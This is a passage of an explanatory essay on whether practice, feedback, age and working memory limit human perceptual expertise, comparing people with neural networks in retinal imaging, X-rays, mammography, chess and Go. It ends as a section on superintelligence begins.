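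In 1993 Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer asked violin students in Berlin how much they had practised alone over the years. The better the group, the more hours its members reported. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study with 39 students in Cleveland, using interviewers who didn't know each student's group. The table shows the average hours of solitary practice by age 18.

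| Violin students | Berlin | Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 |

The Cleveland results cast doubt on the idea that extra practice distinguishes the best students from the good ones. They don't show that the best had practised less, because the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically reliable. In both cities, the least accomplished students had practised much less than the others.

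Macnamara (2014) and colleagues had already combined the results of 88 studies with 11,135 participants. Practice explained 26 per cent of the variation in performance in games, 21 per cent in music, 18 per cent in sports, 4 per cent in education and less than 1 per cent in professions. (These figures are squared correlations. For games, the correlation was 0.51, and 0.51² is 0.26.)

Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, objected that many of those studies had counted activities such as competitions as deliberate practice. When they kept only the studies that met stricter criteria, practice explained 29 per cent of the variation, or 61 per cent after a correction for unreliable measurement. The correction assumes that errors in measuring practice and skill had lowered the figure by about half. This assumption is reasonable if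 people misremember their practice at random, but not if successful people exaggerate how hard they worked. In the 2014 meta-analysis, practice explained 20 per cent of the variation when researchers interviewed people about their past, and 5 per cent when people or computers had kept a log. The studies differed in other ways, but the gap is a reason to distrust people's memories.

*Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, a reply to Ericsson's critics, points out that variables related to practice explained over half of the variation in chess players' peak ratings in a study that two of those critics co-wrote. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* reviews five meta-analyses and concludes that practice is important but usually explains less than half of the variation in performance.

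These percentages don't measure how far practice can take a person. If everyone in a group had practised for 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences in their skill, even if none of them could have played a note without it. The debate does show that equal hours don't produce equal skill. Ericsson and Harwell agree that 10,000 hours, the number that Malcolm Gladwell's book *Outliers* made famous, isn't special. Ericsson estimated that winning an international piano competition takes about 25,000 hours.

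Among the very best performers, the relation between practice and success may reverse. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed data on 34,839 top performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions and leading chess players. The world's best had practised less in their own discipline than those just below them, and had spent more time on other disciplines when young. People who reach that level with relatively little practice probably have other advantages, so among the elite, less practice can go with more ability even if practice helps everybody.

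### Feedback

Practice can teach people to recognise something only if there are reliable signs of it. Daniel Kahneman was known for demonstrating errors in human judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters whose hunches were often right. They set out to write about their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular cues to what is going on, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn them.

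Nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies meet both conditions. An infection produces early signs, and an experienced nurse has seen many sick babies and found out what was wrong with them. Researchers studied nurses who could recognise life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but by asking about particular cases, the researchers uncovered a range of cues. Some hadn't appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A later study confirmed the findings with nurses from a second hospital, and the researchers then created a program to teach new nurses the early signs.

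Stock traders get plenty of practice, and they soon see whether a price went up or down. But they fail the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, traders would already have bought it and the price would have gone up. This limit comes from the market rather than the trader's brain, so any other kind of mind with the same information would face it too, unless it found patterns that every other trader had missed.

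Better training can do more about the second condition. A radiologist who passes a mammogram as normal may not learn for years, if ever, that the woman had cancer. Training on old mammograms with known outcomes can provide the answer immediately, as it did for the novices who learned the gist of abnormality. But the feedback must not be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who felt patients' tongues and predicted which of them would develop typhoid. His predictions kept coming true because he spread the disease by not washing his hands between patients.

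The meta-analysis by Macnamara and colleagues fits the idea that people need regular cues. Practice explained 24 per cent of the variation in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12 per cent in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4 per cent in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. Skill may also be harder to measure in an emergency, which would have lowered the last figure.

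Even people who have learned the right cues may use them inconsistently. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had diagnosed 861 patients from personality tests. For each clinician, he worked out a simple formula that weighted the test scores as that person seemed to. When he applied the formulas to new cases, they were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. The clinicians evidently knew something useful but didn't apply it the same way every time. Radiologists' first impressions of the same mammogram also often change from one viewing to the next.

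### Transfer

Perceptual training usually improves only skills close to what people practised, and in the laboratory the improvement can be very narrow. People who practise judging very short time intervals often get better at judging the same interval with a higher or lower tone, but in most studies they don't get better at judging a longer or shorter interval, even after ten days of training.

Brown and Proulx (2013), in *Increased Signal Complexity Improves the Breadth of Generalization in Auditory Perceptual Learning*, suspected that this was because the tones were so simple. For two, four or ten days, 24 adults practised judging which of two richer sounds lasted longer. The reference sound lasted 90 milliseconds. All three groups improved on that sound and on a higher-pitched version. The ten-day group also improved more than the two-day group on a 220-millisecond sound, which they hadn't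 practised. Everybody took the same tests before and after training, so familiarity with the tests can't explain that difference. But each group had only eight people, and none of them trained on simple tones. Brown and Proulx instead compared their results with an older experiment by other researchers, so something besides the complexity of the sounds might explain the different results.

A better-controlled example comes from vision, where learning often seems tied to one spot on the retina. In 2008, Lu-Qi Xiao, Cong Yu and colleagues trained people to judge contrast at one spot and to do an unrelated task, judging the tilt of lines, at another. The improvement in judging contrast then carried over to the second spot. Researchers can therefore remove at least some of the narrowness found in laboratories by training people differently.

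Transfer to a different field is much harder to produce. In 2016 Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of chess lessons in schools. On average, the children gained about a third of a standard deviation in mathematics, reading and general cognitive ability. But hardly any of the studies compared chess with another new activity, so the children may have benefited from the novelty or the extra attention. Sala and Gobet were able to test this in their 2020 meta-analysis of music training, which covered 54 studies and nearly 7,000 children. In studies that assigned children at random and gave the control group another activity, music had almost no effect on cognitive or academic skills. In a 2019 analysis of several kinds of cognitive training, they and other colleagues also found that people improved on tasks like the ones they had practised and on little else.

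This limit means that a person has to repeat most of the training in each new field, but it doesn't restrict how far they can go in any one field. Somebody who practised for three hours a day would reach 3,000 hours, the total for the fastest player to become a chess master, in less than three years. They could then expect little help from chess in learning to read X-rays.

### Working memory

Chunks let people keep more in mind by making each unit larger, but they don't seem to let people keep many more units. Gobet and Clarkson, in *Chunks in expert memory*, tested this by having twelve players rebuild chess positions after seeing them for five seconds. When they used a computer to rebuild the positions, the largest chunk averaged 14.8 pieces for masters, 9 for club players and 6.3 for novices. The average number of chunks was below three in every group.

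On a physical board, the stronger players seemed to recall up to 4.8 chunks, but they probably had to pause in the middle of a large chunk to pick up more pieces. On the computer, the masters and club players still recalled slightly more chunks than the novices. In Gobet and Simon's experiment with longer viewing times, players of all levels generally recalled three or four chunks, though class A players reached 5.4 after a minute.

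Ericsson and Charness (1994), in *Expert Performance*, put more emphasis on what practice can achieve, and argue that acquired skills can get round the basic limits of working memory. In the best-known case, a student practised recalling digits with Ericsson and Chase for more than 200 hours, and went from about seven digits to nearly eighty. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as race times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a fast mile. But he could remember only about six letters, so the practice had not raised his general memory limit.

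Gobet and Simon's view is closer to Ericsson's than it sounds. They say that the slots in a template work like extra short-term memory for a familiar kind of position, and they disagree with Ericsson mainly about how such structures work.

The limit on how much people can hold in mind at once might also restrict what they can learn to see, if noticing a relation requires holding all its parts in mind. In 2005 the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues asked thirty academics and graduate students to interpret graphs in which several factors interacted. For example, the effect of one factor might depend on a second, and the size of that dependence might depend on a third. People did much worse with four factors than with three, and with five they did no better than chance.

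However, Halford's task required explicit reasoning. Perceptual learning might pick up a relation between five things without the learner ever thinking about them separately. Radiologists who sense something wrong with a breast can't list the properties they are responding to. So the limit on how many things people can relate at once restricts what they can work out step by step, but nobody has shown that it restricts which patterns they can learn to perceive.

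### Age

Absolute pitch is the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison. Most musicians don't have it, and it has long been a textbook example of an ability people must learn in early childhood. In a survey of more than 600 musicians, published in 1998 by Siamak Baharloo and colleagues, 40 per cent of those who had started training by the age of four said they had absolute pitch, compared with 3 per cent of those who had started at nine or later. Families that start children so young may differ from others in their genes and habits, but training clearly matters. The Japanese researcher Ayako Sakakibara taught 24 children aged between two and six to recognise chords in short daily sessions. Two dropped out, and the other 22 acquired absolute pitch. She had no control group, but an ability this rare wouldn't have appeared in all of them by chance.

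Some adults can learn absolute pitch too. In 2020 Yetta Wong and colleagues reported training 43 adults for 12 to 40 hours. Six of them learned to name all twelve notes of the scale with at least 90 per cent accuracy, compared with about 8 per cent for guessing. In 2025 Wong's group described an eight-week course for twelve musicians, who practised for about 21 hours on average. They had to answer within about two seconds, which left little time to work out a note from one they remembered. On average they learned seven notes to the same standard, and two of them learned all twelve.

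Age therefore isn't an absolute barrier, though adults are much less likely to succeed than the children in Sakakibara's study were. The comparison is unfair to the adults, because the children trained every day for a year or more. Nobody knows how many of the other adults would have learned all twelve notes with as much practice.

Starting early is also associated with success in chess. ChessBase's *Handedness, practice and talent in chess* says that players must take up the game seriously by the age of 12 to become at least an international master, the title below grandmaster. In the study of peak ratings, Burgoyne and colleagues (2019) found that players who started seriously at a younger age reached higher ratings than later starters with the same amount of experience. The effect was small. Starting one standard deviation later was associated with a peak rating 0.15 standard deviations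 lower. Children who take up chess early may also be more talented or have more supportive parents, so these results can't show that an adult brain is worse at learning the patterns. Adults who learn to read develop a response to words in the visual word form area, which suggests that at least some visual circuits remain trainable.

### Borrowed hardware

Reading seems to take over circuits that evolved for recognising objects. If all trained perception works this way, people may only be able to learn patterns in a form their senses already handle. Chess diagrams, X-rays and instrument panels aren't very good tests of this idea, because they all consist of shapes in particular places, which human vision is good at.

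A harder case is the spectrogram, a picture of sound in which time runs from left to right, frequency rises from bottom to top, and darker patches show more energy. A spectrogram of a sentence contains most of the information a listener uses to understand speech, but it looks like grey smudges to an untrained viewer. In the 1940s, engineers at Bell Laboratories hoped that deaf people could learn to read speech from spectrograms, but their trainees learned only a few hundred words.

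In 1968 the psychologist Alvin Liberman and colleagues offered the explanation that people have special machinery for decoding speech, which works on what they hear but not on what they see. The sounds of speech overlap, so a consonant looks different depending on the vowel that follows it. At the start of "dee", one of the main bands of energy rises, while at the start of "doo" it falls, but listeners hear the same "d" in both.

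Victor Zue, a speech researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, learned to read speech by eye from spectrograms. He had spent between 2,000 and 2,500 hours studying them when Ronald Cole and colleagues tested him in the late 1970s. He found almost all the speech sounds in sentences he had never heard, and about 85 per cent of his identifications agreed with those of phoneticians who listened to the recordings. He could also read nonsense words, so he wasn't just guessing from context. But he was far slower than a listener, and he explained the rules he was using as he went along. Much of the time he seems to have been reasoning step by step, which a native representation should make unnecessary.

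It takes beginners less time to learn to recognise whole words. In 1984 Beth Greene, David Pisoni and Thomas Carrell reported that eight people with no training in phonetics had learned in about 20 hours to identify spectrograms of fifty words with over 95 per cent accuracy. They got 91 per cent right on new recordings of the same speaker and 76 per cent on a different speaker, but only 48 per cent on a synthetic voice. Their scores on new recordings show that they had learned more than the individual pictures, though ordinary speech uses far more than fifty words.

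Spectrograms may be hard to read partly because the visual system treats them as pictures of objects. A cup is the same cup on a higher shelf, so the visual system largely ignores the change in height. But moving a patch up in a spectrogram raises its frequency and can turn one vowel into another. Children who confuse "b" and "d" have a similar problem with left and right, and they overcome it.

Another possibility is that Zue hadn't practised enough. At ten waking hours a day, a five-year-old has been listening for about 18,000 hours, starting as a baby. That is at least seven times as long as Zue had studied spectrograms. A fairer test would give people many thousands of spectrograms with immediate feedback and a time limit, then check whether they read the words even when trying to ignore them.

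Brown and Proulx made their sounds with The vOICe, a program that converts camera images into sound for blind people, almost like a spectrogram in reverse. It scans a grid of 64 by 64 points from left to right in about a second, playing higher points as higher notes and brighter points as louder ones. With practice, people can recognise some objects from these sounds. They can evidently use sensory information in an unfamiliar form, but nobody has yet shown that doing so becomes as quick and effortless as ordinary sight or hearing.

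### Which limits are well shown

The evidence is strongest that people can't learn to recognise what has no reliable cues, and that expertise in one field helps little in another. The limit of a few chunks in working memory is also well supported in chess, although the exact number depends on how researchers count chunks. None of this proves that there is any regular pattern people can't learn to perceive.

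Learning takes a long time, but the chunk calculation suggests that better training could shorten it. Some adults have acquired absolute pitch, so age is not a complete barrier, though it is still unclear how much harder learning becomes with age. Working memory may restrict which patterns perception can pick up, and people may be able to learn only patterns suited to circuits they already have. Either would be a limit on acquisition, but both claims are mostly conjecture. Spectrogram reading comes closest to supporting the second claim, but Zue's accuracy suggests that the unfamiliar format limited his reading speed more than what he could learn.

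## Patterns machines detect and experts miss, and whether they can be taught

When experts find no pattern in a set of images, it is often hard to know whether one exists. If a neural network trained on labelled images can sort new ones correctly, the images must contain reliable cues, even if nobody has noticed them. Researchers can then try to teach people those cues and compare their scores with the network's.

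When a network detects a pattern that experts miss, people may have overlooked it and learn it easily once somebody points it out, like the shape that distinguishes male chicks from females. They may learn part of it but still perform well below the network. Or they may be unable to perceive it even after long training with good feedback, which would be an acquisition limit in the strict sense. Such a limit is by far the hardest to demonstrate, because failure after fifteen minutes of training is weak evidence that people would still fail after a thousand hours.

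### Sex in retinal photographs

A photograph of the back of the eye shows the optic disc (a bright patch where the optic nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels branching from it, and the fovea, the small area that gives the sharpest vision. Ophthalmologists use these photographs to look for disease, and until recently nobody thought they revealed the patient's sex. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could predict it with an AUC of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

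Poplin's network learned from nearly 1.8 million images. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, clinicians who wrote no code trained a network on about 85,000 images and reached an AUC of 0.93. Its accuracy fell from 86.5 per cent to 78.6 per cent on photographs from a different eye clinic, mostly because it did badly on eyes with a diseased fovea.

Researchers still can't say exactly what these networks detect. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* describes the features as elusive, even with heat maps of which parts of an image most affect a network's answer. A heat map might highlight the optic disc without showing whether the network is responding to the disc's size, colour or edge.

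#### Finding the cues and teaching them

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used heat maps only to generate hypotheses. They trained a small neural network on about 3,300 retinal photographs, then studied its heat maps and some images they had altered to make the network more likely to classify them as male or female. The "male" versions had more prominent blood vessels and a sharper optic disc. The team wrote down fourteen hypotheses and measured each feature in 100 new photographs. Nine of the fourteen differed between the sexes as predicted, and five of those differed again in another 400 photographs. In men, the network of vessels was longer, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

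These differences are small. In the 100 photographs, men's and women's eyes differed in number of branches by 1.07 standard deviations, but in the larger set the difference was only 0.27. Effects often shrink like this when researchers pick the largest ones from a small sample. At 0.27, someone who always chose the eye with more branches as the man's would be right about 58 per cent of the time.

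Delavari and colleagues then taught the cues to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had never worked with such images. Participants saw a man's eye and a woman's side by side and had to choose the man's. They judged 100 pairs without feedback, trained for about fifteen minutes with a short presentation and 50 pairs with feedback, and then took the 100-pair test again.

| | Before training | During practice with feedback | After training |
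|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups went from guessing to getting about two in three right. The study had no untrained control group, but repeating a test without feedback is unlikely to produce a gain that large. The ophthalmologists' years of looking at retinas gave them no advantage, which fits the other evidence that perceptual expertise transfers poorly to new tasks.

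AUC measures how often the man's eye is correctly chosen from a pair, so we can compare people and networks directly. The trained participants scored 0.66, and the network that supplied the cues scored 0.73 on one set of test images and 0.66 on another. Delavari and colleagues conclude that people may have learned everything they could from the network.

People may even have learned more than the five cues. If the cues were completely independent, and a person could measure each one perfectly, the differences would combine to

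√(0.30² + 0.27² + 0.24² + 0.21² + 0.19²) ≈ 0.55 standard deviations,

which is enough to get about 65 per cent of pairs right. But the cues overlap, since a network of vessels with more branches also tends to be longer, so the five together should support a lower score than that. Participants may have picked up other cues from the feedback, or the test may have used pictures with larger differences than usual.

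So far, people have learned this pattern only in part. The gap between 0.66 and Poplin's 0.97 is large, but it doesn't show that people can't perceive the rest, because nobody has identified the remaining cues and taught them, and fifteen minutes is very little practice. A better test would give people thousands of labelled photographs, much as researchers did when they trained novices to detect the gist of an abnormal mammogram.

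#### An online quiz

An earlier attempt was less successful. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) trained a network that correctly classified 82.9 per cent of photographs by sex. To find out what it used, they moved a grey square across each image and recorded how the network's answer changed. Covering the area around the optic disc usually had the largest effect. They then looked through hundreds of images that the network had classified confidently and noticed that certain vessels tended to leave the disc at a wider angle in men.

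The researchers also tested whether the network was detecting a patchy pattern that might form in women's retinas because each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes. If so, it should fail on women with Turner syndrome, who have only one X chromosome. It classified 33 of 36 photographs from these women as female, so the researchers rejected the idea.

Dieck and colleagues built an online quiz on the angle cue, with a tutorial, 50 practice images with feedback, and 50 test images. The 210 people who finished it averaged 54 per cent, and ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else. The best scored around 70 per cent, but they may have been lucky rather than more skilled. With only 50 test images, if all 210 people had a true ability of 54 per cent, two or three would still score 70 by chance.

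The quiz showed one photograph at a time, which is harder than choosing between two. Delavari's trained participants would probably have scored about 61 per cent in this format. That is still higher than the quiz players scored, perhaps because the trained participants had several cues.

Doctors can learn a patient's sex without a photograph, so the practical value of this research depends on whether the same approach can find signs of disease. According to VCHRI's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention* (2026), Ipek Oruc, who supervised the Delavari study, and her team have since trained networks to tell men from women among patients with retinas damaged by diabetes. They matched the two groups for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease so that the networks couldn't use those differences. They want to find out whether the disease looks different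 in men and women.

### Recorded race in X-rays

The cues to a patient's race in medical images seem harder to find. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social, not biological, category. The networks achieved AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. A later network, described in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, reached an AUC of 0.95 on mammograms.

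Gichoya and colleagues tested several possible explanations:

- **Build:** body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55.
- **Disease:** patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61.
- **Breast density:** density and age together gave 0.61 on mammograms, well below the network's 0.81.
- **Bone:** Black patients tend to have denser bones, but when the researchers removed the information about bone density, the AUC for recognising Black patients was still about 0.95.
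- **A combination:** age, sex, disease and build together gave no more than 0.65.

The information also doesn't seem to come from any one part of the image. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with a ninth of a chest X-ray as with the whole. They still did well when the researchers filtered out the coarse structure until no anatomy was recognisable, and they did better than chance even on X-rays shrunk to four pixels by four.

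A network that detects race from X-rays might exploit differences in how hospitals take the images instead of differences between patients. Gichoya and colleagues tested for this with images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, and performance stayed high. But another group got an AUC of only 0.66 on a different set of 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suspect the other group's training method explains the low score. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that training networks on altered copies of images makes them less able to detect race, which could be useful because a network that recognises race might treat patients unequally.

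This is the most plausible example so far of a pattern that people can't perceive, because the signal survives in images where a human viewer sees nothing recognisable. But the claim that radiologists can't detect race rests largely on what Gichoya and colleagues call a "widely held, but tacit, belief" in the profession. The gist of a mammogram is also spread through the tissue, and novices learned some of it from feedback alone. Nobody seems to have trained radiologists on thousands of X-rays labelled by race, and there is a good ethical reason not to, since a radiologist who learned to see race might read the images differently because of it. Until somebody tests people after such training, we can't say whether they could learn to see this pattern.

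### Cancers that readers miss

In breast screening, researchers have tested whether software helps radiologists find cancers they would otherwise overlook. Kristina Lång and colleagues ran the main randomised trial, MASAI, in Sweden with about 106,000 women. For half the women, two radiologists read every mammogram, as usual. For the other half, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas.

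Screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. The rate of false alarms hardly changed. But finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. In results published in January 2026, the rate was 1.55 per thousand women with the software and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the results show that screening with the software was not noticeably worse.

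Radiologists in the trial still decided which women to call back. Presumably they could see something wrong in many of the additional cases once the software showed them where to look, though they may sometimes have just trusted its score.

In PRAIM, a large German study, radiologists chose when to use software to help them read mammograms, so the study wasn't randomised. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it very suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again at a marked area. This happened about 4,000 times. Radiologists dismissed nearly three-quarters of the alerts, but those they accepted led to 204 diagnoses of breast cancer. In these cases, radiologists had missed a sign that they acted on when they looked again. This suggests a failure of attention or judgement, which better training might reduce, rather than a pattern beyond human vision.

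An AI tool that points out signs of disease doesn't necessarily teach doctors to find them unaided. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in Poland studied doctors who had begun using AI to find polyps, small growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22 per cent of the examinations they did without it. The study compared different patients at different times, so the AI may not have caused the fall. But doctors could easily get less practice at looking for growths if a tool always marks them.

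### Chess networks that don't search

Chess masters examine few moves, but they still calculate some of the consequences. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a neural network could play without explicit search. They had Stockfish, a strong conventional chess program, score the legal moves in each position from ten million games played by people on the website Lichess. A network with 270 million adjustable parameters learned to predict those scores. It played by estimating the value of each legal move and choosing the best, without generating any replies. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on Lichess, roughly grandmaster strength.

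Search still played a part, because Stockfish had searched to produce the scores that the network learned to predict from the position alone. Later networks have played better with much less computation. Erik Jenner and colleagues found that a network from the program Leela Chess Zero represents moves it predicts for two turns later, so some looking ahead can happen inside the network.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined whether Ruoss's network uses ideas that chess players would recognise, such as control of the centre. The network processes a position in a series of layers. The researchers could tell whether a human concept was present with up to 85 per cent accuracy from the early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy from the deeper layers, which matter more for choosing a move. They call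 the deeper representations "alien". A simpler possibility is that the human concepts are still there in a form that is harder to read out.

The network's skill depends heavily on familiar positions. In Chess960, a variant in which the back-rank pieces start in shuffled order, the network's play drops close to amateur level. Chess masters show a milder form of this weakness when they try to remember a mirrored board.

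### Extracting new ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. It searches, using a network to decide which lines to examine. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can nevertheless be read from that network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't already have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

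When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, 16,384 of them in one of the layers that Schut and colleagues studied. They represented a concept as a vector, a second list of the same length that gives each number a weight. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

To find these vectors, they proceeded as follows:

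1. They took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The stronger version's choice was likely to involve something learned late in training.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered and rejected.
3. They looked for a vector that scored the chosen line higher than the rejected ones at every step, using as few of the network's numbers as possible.

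In symbols, they solved

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t.

Here v is the concept vector, and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's numbers after t moves of the good line and the bad line. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, (3, 1, 2) in the good line and (1, 1, 4) in the bad one. The vector (1, 0, 0) would score the good line 3 and the bad line 1, so it might represent whatever made the good line better. The good line has to score strictly higher somewhere, or the solution would always be a vector of zeros. Some concepts describe what a plan avoids, and for these the researchers reversed the inequality.

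#### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Many vectors found this way describe something people already know, or fit only one position. To test whether a concept was teachable, Schut and colleagues used an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as a student. They collected other positions in which the same vector favoured the chosen line, and picked a student that agreed with the final AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than a fifth of them. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Training on a useful concept should improve the student's play in new positions more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. Some of these may have been teachable, because the figure includes concepts for which no student with such low agreement was available.

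To test for novelty, the researchers fed AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network. AlphaZero's games produced more varied internal patterns, with about 5 per cent more independent dimensions in the layer with 16,384 numbers. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the patterns in each set of games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates. Of every thousand original candidates, about seventeen would pass both filters.

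The novelty filter is indirect. A concept can pass because grandmasters know it but think it is bad and seldom use it, or because human players reach different kinds of positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts often combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.

#### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

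| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where it provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, which justifies the seemingly wasted move. White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn move. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of the four new ones afterwards.

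Altogether, players improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because if each concept counts as one observation, this mix of gains and losses can't give a standard error much below 0.3. The average gain would still be larger than chance would normally produce, but the evidence is weaker than the published error suggests.

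Even a real gain might not mean that the players learned the concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might simply start looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think top players are less susceptible because such players look for unusual ideas anyway. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions could have settled the question. The researchers made this comparison with the student network, but not with the grandmasters. Their only way of separating the effect of teaching from differences in puzzle difficulty was to assign puzzles to the two tests at random.

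*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), the earlier version of the paper, discusses a concept that the grandmasters didn't learn and suggests that they may have overthought some puzzles. They had plenty of time, so the experiment also can't show whether they came to see the new ideas at a glance or worked them out by calculation after learning what sort of move to consider. Showing them new positions for five seconds, as de Groot did, would be a better test of perception.

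The experiment gives reasonable evidence that the best human players had overlooked some ideas that they could at least partly learn. It doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can learn, because the researchers had already discarded concepts that another network couldn't learn from a few examples.

### Go after AlphaGo

Expert players of the board game Go are a much larger group, and they have had years to learn from machines. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game surprised the commentators, because a human professional would almost never have played it.

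In 2023 Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues published an analysis of 5.8 million moves that professional Go players had made over 71 years. They judged the quality of each move with a modern Go program. The quality of human play had changed little for decades, then rose soon after AlphaGo's victory. Players also began to choose moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these were more likely to be good than earlier novelties. For instance, professionals now often invade a corner very early in the game, which teachers used to discourage.

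There was no control group here either, but such a sudden change after decades of little progress is hard to explain without AI. It is less clear what players learned. Another study, of about 750,000 professional moves, found that younger players improved more than older ones and that the largest improvement was in the opening, the easiest part of the game to memorise. Professionals may be copying a program's first moves without understanding them, although players who deviate from memorised moves soon have to think for themselves. In an earlier paper, Shin and colleagues found that players improved mainly after programs that showed their analysis as well as their moves became available, which fits the idea that players also learned some of the reasons behind the moves.

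One Go pattern passed directly from a machine to a human player. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. It found that KataGo often fails to detect when a large, ring-shaped group of its stones is about to be captured, a weakness no human player had discovered. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method from the program's games and in 2023 used it, without help from a computer, to win 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo.

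## Is the human limit the advantage an AI would have?

As Pelrine's games against KataGo showed, machines can notice things that people miss. A bolder claim is that this is the main reason they can outperform people. It depends on four premises:

1. Experts outperform novices largely because they have better representations.
2. People can build such representations only within limits.
3. Machines can go beyond those limits.
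4. This difference explains more of the machines' advantage than speed, memory, search or the ability to run many copies.

The argument draws partly on Yudkowsky's idea of new sensory modalities and partly on the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could far surpass ours. It could do what a human mind does, but much faster. It could consist of a large number of lesser minds working together. Or it could have what he calls quality superintelligence, thinking at least as fast as a person but far better.

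Bostrom supports the idea of quality with comparisons. Elephants and whales have bigger brains than people, but they can't use complex language or make long-term plans. Some intelligent people can't recognise faces or follow a tune, apparently because they lack particular circuits. There may therefore be valuable talents that no human has, because nobody has the circuits for them. Bostrom also doubts that numbers can make up for a lack of quality, since an office building full of hack writers couldn't have written Proust's novel.

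These comparisons are suggestive, but they prove less than they seem to. In 2014 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that an elephant's cortex has only about a third as many neurons as a human one, so a shortage of neurons might explain the elephant's limitations after all. It wouldn't explain those of the pilot whale, which may have about twice as many cortical neurons as we do. People who can't recognise faces show that a missing circuit can deprive someone of an ability that others have, but not that there are useful abilities everybody lacks.

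### Recognising patterns and imagining outcomes

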